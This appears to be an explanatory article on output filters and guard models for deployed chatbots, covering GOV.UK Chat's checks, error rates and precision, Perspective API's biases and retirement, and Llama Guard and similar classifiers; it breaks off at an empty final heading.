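# Output Filters in Deployed Language Models: Toxicity, Hallucination and Off-Topic Answers

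## What an output filter does and how its mistakes are counted

An output filter is a program that inspects text a large language model has written and determines whether the user sees it. Companies that deploy these models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, cannot know in advance what every answer will contain. Some answers insult people or give dangerous instructions, some state invented facts, and some are unrelated to the job the operator gave the assistant. The filter sits outside the model and can block, change, replace or just record an answer. Many operators run a similar check on what the user types, and engineers call both kinds of check "guardrails".

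### One question through a deployed system

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about tax, benefits, visas and other public services, is a convenient example because its developers have published detailed information about how it works. *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in October 2025, describes how the system handles a question sent from a user's phone. Software first checks the text for patterns that match phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. If it finds a match, the system rejects the question and tells the user. A language model also sorts the question by type, such as a greeting, a request for advice or something that government guidance can answer, and the type determines how the system responds. The developers' documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, describes another input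 check, a model call that returns pass or fail depending on whether the user is trying to manipulate the chatbot.

If the question gets through, the system searches about 100,000 government pages, split into roughly 700,000 passages, for the passages closest to it in meaning. The main model (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, at the time of the record) uses them to write an answer. The system then calls a language model again to check the answer, this time with rules against things such as personal information, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. The model returns either an all-clear or the numbers of the rules that the answer triggered, for example "3, 4". The user sees the answer only if it passes.

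The team decided on this last step in July 2024. Testers had drawn out problematic answers that the developers did not believe they could prevent by rewording the model's instructions, according to *Output guardrails* (2024), the team's note on the decision. The step also affects speed. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, according to Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Users liked streaming, which shows the first part of an answer while the model is still writing the rest, but the team would have to redesign some of the guardrails to use it.

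A check can also fail to run. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service passes prompts and answers through a set of classifiers, but if these are down or too slow, the request completes without them. Engineers call this failing open. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* tells developers to look for an error message in the response, which is the only sign that the text wasn't filtered. A developer who overlooks the message shows users unchecked answers. A system that fails closed withholds every answer until the check has returned a result, so a broken filter stops the whole service.

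### Four ways to build a check

Word rules need the least computation. In GOV.UK Chat's input check, an @ sign with text on both sides and no spaces counts as an email address, and sixteen digits in a row count as a payment card. Such rules are fast and predictable, but they match only the form of a text. The card rule would also flag a sixteen-digit reference number, and a list of swear words would miss an insult made of ordinary words.

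A small classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails* describes one that splits prompts and answers into sentences and scores each one on how likely it is to contain inappropriate content. Microsoft's classifiers cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grade each on four severity levels from "safe" to "high".

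The output check in GOV.UK Chat is another type of filter, a language model used as a judge. The operator writes the rules in ordinary language and asks the model whether a text complies. Some developers train a language model specially for this work, called a guard model. Changing the policy can be as simple as editing the instructions, but a judge is expensive to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge as capable as the main model could double the cost of the service. A judge also tends to answer yes or no, whereas a classifier gives a score. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of a guard model adapted to a local linguistic context, gets a score by using the probability that the model assigned to the first token of its verdict.

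An activation probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes for every token, rather than on the text itself. The simplest version multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results for each token and averages the sums over the whole text. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that their best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro acting as judges, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. However, their probes look for cyberattack requests in what users type, and the team leaves probes on the model's own answers to future work. Probes trained on short texts also did badly on long ones until the team changed their design.

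With any kind of filter, the operator has to choose what happens when it flags an answer. Blocking replaces the answer with a stock message. Rewriting keeps most of the answer. CNOE's *Slack Input/Output Guardrails*, a design for assistants in the workplace messaging program Slack, replaces passwords and personal data with a placeholder and posts doubtful claims with a warning that some of the information could not be verified. The main model can also generate the answer again, which OpenAI's *How to use guardrails* suggests for output so malformed that other software cannot read it. Fallback sends the request to a different, usually less capable, model. The filter can also log its result without the user noticing, which is a cautious way to try out a new check.

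### What counts as a bad answer

Toxicity has no agreed definition. One common definition, used by the raters in *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), covers comments that are rude or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion. This definition depends on how readers react, which varies from reader to reader. The same rating form allows for such differences between groups by asking people to estimate what percentage of non-binary people would find a comment toxic.

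What counts as toxic also depends on the setting. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), which studies conversations among software developers, separates hostility towards people from strong language about code, and allows that harsh technical criticism can be non-toxic if it stays professional. *ToxiREX* (2026) re-examined its annotators' disagreements about toxic comments and attributed some to error and others to genuine differences of perspective, for which there is no right label. *Combating Toxic Language* (2025), a review of the field, notes that a broad definition risks flagging harmless language, while a narrow one misses toxicity that is only implied. A toxicity filter's error rate therefore depends on whose labels it is measured against, and can rise or fall without any change to the filter.

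Hallucination, the usual word for a model's invented facts, covers failures of both groundedness and factuality. Groundedness is whether the supplied source documents support a statement, and factuality is whether the statement is true. Suppose an outdated staff handbook gives employees 25 days of leave when the correct figure is now 28. If an assistant reads the handbook and answers "25", its answer is grounded but wrong. An answer of "28" would be correct but ungrounded, because the handbook doesn't support it. A groundedness check only has to compare two texts, while a factuality check needs some independent source of truth.

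Product descriptions often blur factual accuracy and faithfulness to the source. Microsoft defines ungrounded material as information that is "non-factual or inaccurate from what was present in the source materials". Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists them separately, requiring an answer to strictly follow the passages the system retrieved and its facts to hold up against GOV.UK sources. The standard for accuracy is still the government's own website, so an answer that repeated an error from the website would count as accurate.

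People also disagree about what counts as a hallucination in narrower cases, such as references. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested programs that look for fabricated references in scientific papers and found that their ranking depends on whether a real paper cited with the wrong details counts as a hallucination. Conferences have not agreed on whether it does.

An off-topic answer may be polite, true and useful. It is bad only if it falls outside what the operator wants the assistant to do. A good recipe for lentil soup is off-topic in GOV.UK Chat but not in a cooking app. OpenAI's tutorial builds a toy assistant that may talk only about cats and dogs, so a question about horses gets a stock refusal. The assistant at first answers a question about the best dogs for cat lovers with a list of ten breeds. The tutorial then adds an output check that forbids recommending particular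 breeds, and the same question gets an apology.

Safety training changes how the main model itself answers, so it may decline to write something harmful, while an output filter catches harmful text after the model has written it. Slack describes its filters as an additional layer on top of the safety measures built into the language models it uses. Kramár and colleagues say such a layer is needed because current training does not make models refuse harmful requests reliably enough. Users can get the same polite refusal from either, but an operator who wants fewer wrong refusals has to know which one to adjust, because retraining the model does not fix a filter that is too strict.

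### Counting the mistakes

Most checks produce a score, and the filter acts when the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the filter block fewer acceptable answers but miss more bad ones. In OpenAI's tutorial, the breed check grades answers from 1 to 5 and blocks anything at 3 or higher. The list of ten breeds scored 5. The tutorial also included a request for general advice to a new dog owner as an example that should pass, but the answer scored 3, so the filter blocked it too. A threshold of 4 would have let the advice through and still stopped the list, but it would also have let through any answer with a bad but borderline recommendation.

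The false positive rate is the share of acceptable answers that the filter flags. The miss rate is the share of unacceptable answers that it lets through, and the catch rate is one minus the miss rate. False positives are a serious problem in practice. *TWGuard* reports from field experience that they degrade the service for users and raise maintenance costs, and Kramár and colleagues gave the most weight to false positives on ordinary traffic when they set their thresholds. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) counts the delay that checking adds as a further loss.

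Neither rate tells an operator how far to trust a flag. That is precision, the share of flagged answers that are in fact unacceptable, and it depends on the base rate, the share of all answers that are unacceptable before filtering:

precision = (catch rate × base rate) / (catch rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all answers that are bad and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all answers that are good but flagged.

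Suppose a service produces 1,000,000 answers, of which 0.5% are bad, and its filter catches 90% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The filter makes 4,500 correct flags and 9,950 wrong ones, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 31%. If better safety training cuts bad answers to 0.05% and the filter's error rates stay the same, it makes 450 correct flags and 9,995 wrong ones, and its precision falls to about 4%.

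| | 0.5% of answers bad | 0.05% of answers bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 5,000 | 500 |
| Bad answers caught | 4,500 | 450 |
| Bad answers missed | 500 | 50 |
| Good answers | 995,000 | 999,500 |
| Good answers wrongly flagged | 9,950 | 9,995 |
| Precision | 31% | 4% |

The filter is no worse than before, but about 22 of every 23 flags are now wrong, because bad answers have almost disappeared while the good answers that produce false alarms are as numerous as ever. To get back to 31% precision, the operator would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%, a tenth of the current rate. Actual precision may be even lower than calculated, since the calculation assumes that the bad answers left after training are as easy to catch as the old ones, and they could well be the subtle ones. Researchers have measured the same sharp drop in precision with Perspective API, a comment classifier, on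 the output of models trained to be less toxic.

Kim and colleagues calculated the precision of their citation checkers at a base rate of 2% fabricated references. The best independent checker, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 48% of the fabrications in their test set and wrongly flagged 5% of genuine references, which gives a precision of about 16%. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% but also flagged 70% of the genuine references, so fewer than one in 35 of its flags would be right. The checker with the higher ratio of catch rate to false positive rate has the better precision at any base rate, but whether it is worth the reviewers' time depends on the base rate.

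The base rate is awkward to measure because someone has to read and label a sample of unfiltered answers. Most published figures cover users' questions rather than the model's answers. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) puts malicious requests at roughly 8% of real-world traffic, and at that rate the filter in the example would have a precision of 89%. In the GOV.UK Chat pilots, the Government Digital Service counted 508 attempts at manipulation among some 26,500 questions, or 1.9%. But a malicious question does not always get a bad answer, especially from a model trained to refuse, and *PreAct-Bench* treats its 8% only as the closest available stand-in for how often models misbehave. An operator who uses the rate of malicious questions as the base rate for bad answers will probably greatly overestimate the filter's precision.

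### Several checks at once

Operators usually run more than one check. Suppose five checks run on every answer, any of them can block it, and each wrongly flags 1% of good answers independently of the others. A good answer passes all five with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%, so together they flag about 4.9% of good answers. In the service with 995,000 good answers, that is roughly 48,800 wrong flags, compared with 9,950 from a single check. The GOV.UK Chat team put all its output rules into a single model call, mainly to save money and time, but each rule in the prompt is still another chance to block a good answer. In its 2024 note, the team singles out false positives as something to watch because too many would restrict what the service could do.

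Real checks are not independent. The combined rate for all five could be anywhere from 1%, if they always flagged the same good answers, to 5%, if they never flagged the same one. Language models tend to share weaknesses, so their mistakes are more likely to overlap. In a separate test on papers from 2024 and 2025, eight of the twelve language models that Kim and colleagues compared wrongly flagged between 59.5% and 88.7% of the genuine references. Most of these eight were treating papers newer than their training data as fabricated, so adding another of them as a second check would have helped little.

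Checks that rely on different incomplete sources come closer to the other extreme. When Kim and colleagues also let Claude Sonnet 4.6 make up to five database lookups per reference, its false positive rate rose about 3.4-fold. They attribute the rise to the model's tendency to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found no match, even though any single database lacks many real papers.

Checks that make the same mistakes raise fewer false alarms in total than independent checks would, but they also catch fewer bad answers. If five checks each miss 10% of bad answers, together they would miss one in 100,000 if their misses were independent, but one in ten if they all missed the same answers. OpenAI warns that a language model used as a guardrail has the same vulnerabilities as the model it guards, and recommends combining it with word rules or older kinds of classifier, which fail in different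 ways.

In another arrangement, the second check reviews only what the first one flags. ServiceNow, a business software company, runs a guard model and calls a larger language model only when the guard model raises a flag. The larger model overrides the flag if there is clear evidence of a mistake. If two independent checks are each as accurate as the one in the example, and the filter blocks an answer only when both flag it, the false positive rate falls to 0.01% and the catch rate to 81%. At a base rate of 0.05%, that means 405 correct flags and about 100 wrong ones, a precision of 80% instead of 4%, but 45 more bad answers get through. Kramár and colleagues use a variant in which the probe decides the clear cases, whether good or bad, and a language model judges the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total. The combination made fewer errors than either one alone, although the margins of error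 were wide.

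## Perspective API, a comment classifier applied to model output

Perspective API is a free online service that scores how toxic a text is from 0 to 1. It also separately scores insults, threats, profanity and a few other categories. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 to help websites moderate reader comments. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service, and puts its peak traffic at 500 million requests a day.

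Jigsaw will close Perspective API on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind and offers no direct help with moving to another one. For years Perspective was the standard way to measure the toxicity of language models, so many published results will be impossible to recheck after it closes.

Jigsaw trained the classifier on labelled comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the annotators' instructions were looser than Jigsaw's published definition of toxicity. The definition requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion, but annotators could mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition.

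Jigsaw intended Perspective's scores to help human moderators, give commenters feedback on their drafts and organise discussions. In *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022) note that Perspective's model card, which sets out its proper uses, lists automated moderation as a "use to avoid". An output filter that blocks a chatbot's answer based on a score, without human review, is very close to automated moderation. Rauh and colleagues also doubt that the scores mean much for generated text that differs from online comments in length, topic or style.

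### From reader comments to language models

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, did much to make Perspective a standard measure of toxicity in language models. They collected 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and cut each sentence in half. A language model received the first half, called the prompt, and continued it for up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Perspective then scored the continuation. The team repeated this 25 times per prompt and measured the probability that at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or higher. Across the five models they tested, including GPT-3, this probability was between 0.82 and 0.90 for toxic prompts and still between 0.44 and 0.60 for non-toxic prompts.

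This is a strict measure. If each continuation independently had a 1% chance of being toxic, 22% of prompts would produce at least one toxic continuation out of 25. But even a 1% rate may be too high. *GLaM* (2021), a Google paper that used the same prompts and scorer to test the company's own model, warns that even one toxic suggestion in 100 is likely to be very problematic for applications.

When Gehman and colleagues blocked GPT-2, a small early model, from using a list of profanity and slurs, its toxicity probability for toxic prompts fell only from 0.88 to 0.81.

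Other researchers soon used Perspective for several purposes, and Hartmann and colleagues sorted 223 of their papers by use. In 83 papers, researchers tested Perspective itself, usually as a baseline for other classifiers. They used it to evaluate language models in 61, to study online discussions in 50, and to remove toxic text from training data in 29.

Using Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the model trained on it creates a circular test. Suppose Perspective wrongly gives high toxicity scores to friendly posts about being gay. A developer who deletes high-scoring pages from the training data deletes those posts, and the finished model rarely writes anything like them. If the developer then grades the model with Perspective, the classifier's mistake improves the result. Insults that Perspective fails to recognise stay in the training data, and Perspective misses them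 again when the model produces them. To find either mistake, the developer needs a separate assessment, preferably by people.

### DeepMind's experiment of 2021

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) collected those opinions in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. The team, at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web pages. The model only continued the text it received and had none of the safety training that today's chatbots get, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The experiment is still useful because it compared an output filter with a change to the model itself on the same prompts.

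The team changed the model by filtering its training data. They scored the documents with Perspective, removed those that scored above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents.

The team filtered output with a different classifier, built from the language model BERT and trained on labelled online comments, so that Perspective would not both filter the output and grade it. The filter scored the model's first continuation and released it if the score was below 0.01. If not, the model generated another, up to four in all. If none passed, the filter released the one with the lowest score, so the user always got an answer, even if all four were bad.

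The table gives the probability that Perspective scored at least one of 25 continuations above 0.5.

| | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Strictest data filter | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Both | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The output filter did better than the strictest data filter and needed no retraining, although the model sometimes had to generate four continuations to deliver one. The data filter also raised the model's average prediction error to roughly that of a model less than a third of its size, and lowered its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of whether a model can follow a long passage, from 50.1% to 34.9%.

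The two filters worked well together, probably because a filter that picks the best of four needs at least one good continuation to pick. If 90% of a model's continuations of some prompt are toxic, all four attempts will be toxic 66% of the time. If better training data cuts the 90% to 50%, all four will be toxic only 6% of the time. (Both figures assume independent attempts and a classifier that makes no mistakes.)

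Some of the measured toxicity came from stopping the output after 20 tokens, which can cut a word in half and leave an accidental swear word at the end. When the team allowed up to 100 tokens and removed unfinished sentences, the results for toxic prompts were similar: 0.86 with no filter, 0.29 with the output filter, 0.24 with the strictest data filter and 0.05 with both.

### What human raters thought of the flagged text

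The team then asked human raters to judge 300 continuations from each version of the model, with at least three raters for each continuation. The raters broadly agreed that the filters worked, since they also judged versions with lower average Perspective scores to be less toxic on average.

The raters disagreed with Perspective about the highest-scoring continuations. Among those above 0.75, the share that raters considered toxic dropped as the filtering got stronger, and after the strongest filtering most were false positives. Precision fell because bad answers had become rare, as in the worked example of the previous section. It may also have fallen because the output filter had already removed the continuations that its own classifier recognised as toxic, so the ones that Perspective still scored highly were those on which the two classifiers disagreed.

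Welbl and colleagues print seven high-scoring continuations from a version with both filters. One describes a beer (0.90) and another advertises double bass lessons (0.95). Five of the seven contain a word such as "spiciness" or "spiccato", whose first letters spell an ethnic slur, and this may have raised their scores.

Words for identities also frequently triggered high scores. In the untreated model, 4.1% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". After the strictest data filtering, 30.2% did. The share containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and the rest unclear.

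Human ratings are not a perfect standard either. The raters' agreement with one another was 0.49, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is no more than chance. They were unsure, for example, whether to count sarcasm, neutral reports of crime or rudeness about Nazis. Perspective also seems to match human judgement less well on generated text than on human writing. When three members of Gehman's team judged 100 texts of each kind, their agreement with Perspective was 88% for web documents and 80% for text by GPT-2.

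### Text by and about minority groups

Welbl and colleagues measured the model's loss on text by and about different groups to find out whether filtering affected some more than others. Loss measures how badly a model predicts real text, and it is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the words that actually come next. A model with a high loss on a dialect will probably write it poorly, and perhaps understand it poorly too.

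Filtering the training data raised the loss for every group, but most for marginalised ones. Before filtering, the model's losses on Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors were almost equal, at 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for the women. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase afterwards. Tweets in African-American English already had a higher loss than tweets in white-aligned English, 5.53 compared with 4.77, and filtering widened the gap.

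The likely cause is bias in Perspective. It scored 27.9% of the tweets in African-American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of other tweets, so a filter based on its scores removes a larger share of text in that dialect. Low thresholds made the problem worse. Welbl's team considers thresholds of 0.7 to 0.9 advisable for moderating comments, but its data filters used thresholds of 0.2 or lower, which removed many documents that the classifier was unsure about. Jigsaw had focused its work to reduce bias on higher scores.

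The same bias affected the grading. With tweets as prompts, Perspective estimated the data-filtered model's probability of toxicity at 0.22 for African-American English and 0.14 for white-aligned English, but human raters' average toxicity scores were 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, a difference smaller than the margin of error.

None of these losses came from the output filter, which the team tested separately. An output filter does not change the model, so it can only harm a group through the continuations it rejects. For a filter that releases the best of four continuations, the team calculated that loss would rise by at most 0.09 to 0.13 on text about men, women and four ethnic groups, with no clear pattern against minorities. The calculation did not cover dialects.

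This result is less reassuring than it looks, because a filter can be badly biased and hardly change the average loss. Suppose a filter flags every text that mentions an actress and lets through only a tiny fraction of them, ε, at random. The probability that the system produces any particular text of this kind falls to no less than ε times what it was. Loss is the negative logarithm of probability, averaged over the tokens in the text. For a text of n tokens, therefore:

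increase in loss per token ≤ ln(1/ε) / n

If the filter lets through one in 100 million texts about actresses, ln(1/ε) is about 18.4. For a text of 100 tokens, the loss per token rises by at most 0.18, about 5% of the untreated model's loss on sentences about actresses. For 500 tokens, it rises by at most 0.04. The rise is this small, even though in practice users would never read about an actress, because the filter reduces the probability once for the whole text and the average spreads that reduction over every token.

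A large increase in loss for one group is therefore evidence of bias, but a small increase doesn't establish whether the filter is biased. An operator would learn more by running acceptable texts about each group through the filter and comparing the false positive rates.

### What a score of 0.7 means

Researchers disagree about how to read Perspective's scores. Welbl and colleagues treat the score as the probability that a text is toxic, so a text scoring 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one scoring 0.5, but not necessarily more offensive. Gehman and colleagues do the same because Jigsaw calibrated the scores, matching each one to the share of toxic texts at that level in a labelled set. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set that was half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike any real collection of text. They think the score is only the model's confidence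 under an assumed even split.

Both descriptions can be correct, since a score may be an accurate probability for the balanced set and much too high for ordinary traffic. But they lead to very different thresholds. If the score were the probability that an answer is toxic, an operator could set the threshold by comparing how bad the two mistakes are. An operator who considers a missed toxic answer as bad as a wrongly blocked one would block everything above 0.5, while one who considers it nine times as bad would block everything above 0.1.

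If the score assumes an even split, the operator first has to correct it for the base rate:

odds that the answer is toxic = score / (1 − score) × base rate / (1 − base rate)

At a base rate of 1%, a score of 0.7 means the answer has only a 2.3% chance of being toxic. An operator who considers blocking a harmless answer as bad as letting a toxic one through would need a threshold of 0.99, not 0.5. The right threshold also changes whenever the base rate does, for instance after the developer improves the model's safety training. Even the corrected figure is only reliable if the model's toxic answers resemble the toxic comments in Jigsaw's set, so it's safer to choose a threshold by labelling a sample of the service's own answers.

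One threshold may not suit every language, either. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024) machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The German versions scored higher, by a median of 0.085, whereas Italian tweets scored almost the same as their translations. A moderator using the threshold of 0.7 that Perspective's documentation recommended would have removed ten times more tweets in German than in English.

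To check whether translation software had softened the swearing, the team also translated Italian tweets into German and English, and got similar results. German Wikipedia summaries also scored higher than English ones. More than a tenth of the scores for tweets from German-speaking countries fell on a few exact values, which suggests a fault in the classifier. The team could not inspect it to find the cause. The classifier can also score text in other languages too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

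### Retraining, length and context

Jigsaw retrained the classifier from time to time without always telling its users, who could not go back to an earlier version. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) by rescoring the RealToxicityPrompts prompts in February 2023. About 10,000 prompts that had counted as toxic in 2020 no longer did, while 232 were newly counted as toxic. The researchers reported a net fall of 49% in the number of toxic prompts, and Hartmann's review repeats that figure, but the counts in their table (21,744 before and 11,676 after) give a fall of 46%.

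Many of the changes were corrections. "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and "Are you developing an IoT product" from 0.78 to 0.02. The retrained classifier may well have been better, but its scores were no longer comparable with the old ones. Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the output of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that ranks language models. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place, where first is the least toxic, although its output had not changed. In a deployed filter, such an unannounced update would immediately change the false positive rate and the miss rate, and an operator who did not regularly check a fixed set of examples might not notice.

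A more basic problem is that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, according to Hartmann and colleagues, and Jigsaw's documentation does not mention the limit. That may be enough for a short comment, but it covers little more than the first paragraph of a chatbot's answer. To check the rest, an operator would have to split the answer into pieces and score each one, which gives every answer several chances of a false alarm.

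The classifier also scores each text without the conversation around it. Rauh and colleagues give the example of a programmer who writes "I launched experiments with a bug in them. They should all be killed." On its own, the second sentence looks like a threat. The classifier can just as easily miss a hateful answer from a chatbot, because "Yes, they are" is harmless or hateful depending on what the user asked.

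Without context, a classifier has to rely heavily on the words themselves. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, wrote 250 short texts to expose this weakness. Perspective gave "You look so good in that dress, and probably even better with it off" a score of 0.23, whereas the researchers' average rating was 0.85. It classified all 18 harmless examples with swear words, such as people celebrating good news, as toxic. Perspective caught only 5% of the toxic texts in the set, but that figure is a poor guide to its miss rate in normal use, because the researchers deliberately chose texts it would get wrong and kept many of them only after checking that they scored below 0.5.

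### Jigsaw's own disclosures

Critics know about many of these faults because Jigsaw published them. Jigsaw found in early evaluations that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because they named an identity, and it later ran a public competition on the problem. It also released model cards, advice on thresholds, some of its training data and a partial description of the classifier's design, and it warned users that it could not announce every update. Hartmann and colleagues call this openness rare among commercial providers. They caution that the amount of criticism does not show that Perspective was worse than its competitors, which nobody can examine in the same way. In tests on real-world hate speech, Perspective performed poorly, but still better than classifiers from academic researchers.

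Jigsaw therefore has a good answer to researchers who used the scores for purposes its model card advised against, but its answer on bias is weaker. It did not publish who its annotators were or how they labelled the comments, so outsiders can measure the higher scores for African-American English but cannot tell whether they come from the annotators, their instructions or the choice of comments. Jigsaw also did not make old versions of the classifier available, even though it knew that the scores changed.

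Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release its models and annotation guidelines when the service closes. They have also saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that researchers can compare new classifiers with Perspective. These scores don't cover new model output, so operators will need another classifier or a guard model, which can take its definition of toxicity from a written policy.

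## Llama Guard and other language models that judge text against a written policy

Llama Guard is a family of language models that Meta trains to judge conversations between people and chatbots. Meta released the first version in 2023. The models take a list of forbidden categories as input along with the text to check, whereas Perspective API applies one built-in definition of toxicity. Anyone can download the models and run them on their own computers, so operators can keep using the same version indefinitely.

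### How Llama Guard reaches a verdict

The operator's software gives Llama Guard one prompt containing an instruction to check either the user's message or the chatbot's reply, a numbered list of forbidden categories with short descriptions, and the conversation. Llama Guard then writes "safe" or "unsafe". If the text is unsafe, it also writes the number of the category that the text violates.

Suppose the policy has three categories: violence (1), other crimes (2) and private information (3). A user asks what to do about a neighbour who keeps blocking his drive. The chatbot suggests a polite note and, if that fails, letting down the neighbour's tyres at night. The guard should output "unsafe" and "2". An input check would not have caught this, because the question was harmless.

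The verdict also provides a score, because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token before it writes one. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.80, "safe" 0.16 and all other tokens together 0.04, the score is:

score = P("unsafe") / (P("unsafe") + P("safe")) = 0.80 / 0.96 ≈ 0.83

A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would block this reply, and the operator can change the threshold without retraining the model or rewording the policy. The category comes after the verdict, so it may help a human reviewer but does not affect the score.

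Researchers usually sum up the accuracy of a guard model in one number, F1, which combines precision with the catch rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate)

Both must be high for F1 to be high. A filter with 90% precision that catches only 10% of bad answers scores 18%.

*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) compares the first three versions of Llama Guard on five sets of user questions and five sets of chatbot replies.

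| Version | Year | Parameters | Average F1 on questions | Average F1 on replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 2023 | 7 billion | 66.9% | 60.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 2024 | 8 billion | 72.0% | 71.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2024 | 8 billion | 79.9% | 71.2% |

Llama Guard 4 (2025), the newest version in comparisons published in 2026, has 12 billion parameters and also judges images, which previously required a separate version of Llama Guard 3. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested versions 3 and 4 on three sets of replies, and both averaged 82.2%. On these tests, nearly all the progress on replies came with the second version, so operators who use Llama Guard only to filter text output have gained little from later upgrades.

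### Fixed policies and policies supplied at run time

Google's ShieldGemma, the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard and IBM's Granite Guardian also give a short verdict, but they differ in what they cover. ShieldGemma comes in three sizes, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and its policy covers only four types of harm. WildGuard judges the question, the reply and whether the reply is a refusal.

Developers train such models on a fixed set of categories. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, argue that no single set suits every service. They work for Roblox, an online games platform popular with children, and give the example of dating conversations, which may be fine in a product for adults but not in one for children. An operator can edit the categories in Llama Guard's prompt, but the model may still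 judge by the ones it learned in training.

OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard for operators with their own rules. The operator supplies a policy document at run time, and the model reasons about how the policy applies to the text before it gives a verdict. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a healthcare company that wants its chatbot to explain general wellness but never to diagnose. A guard with a fixed policy might block both kinds of answer or allow both.

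Suleymanov's team tested this flexibility on 100 Wikipedia edits, half of them vandalism. With Wikipedia's vandalism rules as its policy, the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard judged 90% correctly. The ordinary gpt-oss-20b model, without the special training, judged 86% correctly. A difference of four edits is weak evidence that the special training helped. Even if the models disagreed on only those four edits, one of two equally good models would be right on all four by chance one time in eight.

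On BeaverTails, a public set of questions and replies, the specially trained model had an F1 of 70%, compared with 78% for the ordinary one. Part of the gap may exist because Suleymanov and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard a policy from MLCommons, an industry body, while the people who labelled BeaverTails used 14 categories of their own. A model that follows its policy correctly is scored as wrong wherever the two disagree.

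### What a check costs

Llama Guard runs quickly because it generates few tokens. Sai and colleagues measured an average of 111 milliseconds and fewer than four tokens per check for Llama Guard 3 on one Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip. GuardReasoner, a guard of the same size that writes out its reasoning first, took 4.4 seconds and 289 tokens. Checking a million answers one after another would occupy the chip for about 31 hours with Llama Guard 3 and 51 days with GuardReasoner. In practice, a server checks many answers at once, which reduces the chip time per answer for both.

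GuardReasoner, the slower model, was also more accurate, with an average F1 of 83.8% compared with 75.6%, but its written reasoning probably accounts for little of the gain. Its developers trained it on data from four of the eight collections that Sai's team used for testing, and WildGuard, which writes out no reasoning, averages 82.5% on the same tests. Sai's team also trained a model on GuardReasoner's data to reason in internal numerical states instead of words. This model matched GuardReasoner's accuracy in 0.34 seconds per check.

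For the other guards that give only a short verdict, the compute needed for each check depends mainly on the size of the model and the length of the text. WildGuard, with 7 billion parameters, should need about as much as Llama Guard 3, and the largest ShieldGemma roughly three times as much. The compute needed for gpt-oss-safeguard is harder to predict because it depends on how long the model reasons. The model also has to process the operator's whole policy for every check.

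Hardware also makes a large difference to speed. Roblox's guard, which has 8 billion parameters, took 870 milliseconds to read 770 tokens and write 20 on a rented Amazon server. Nandwana and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, but a user would notice the delay if the service repeated the check several times during one answer.

### The Safety-Flag comparison

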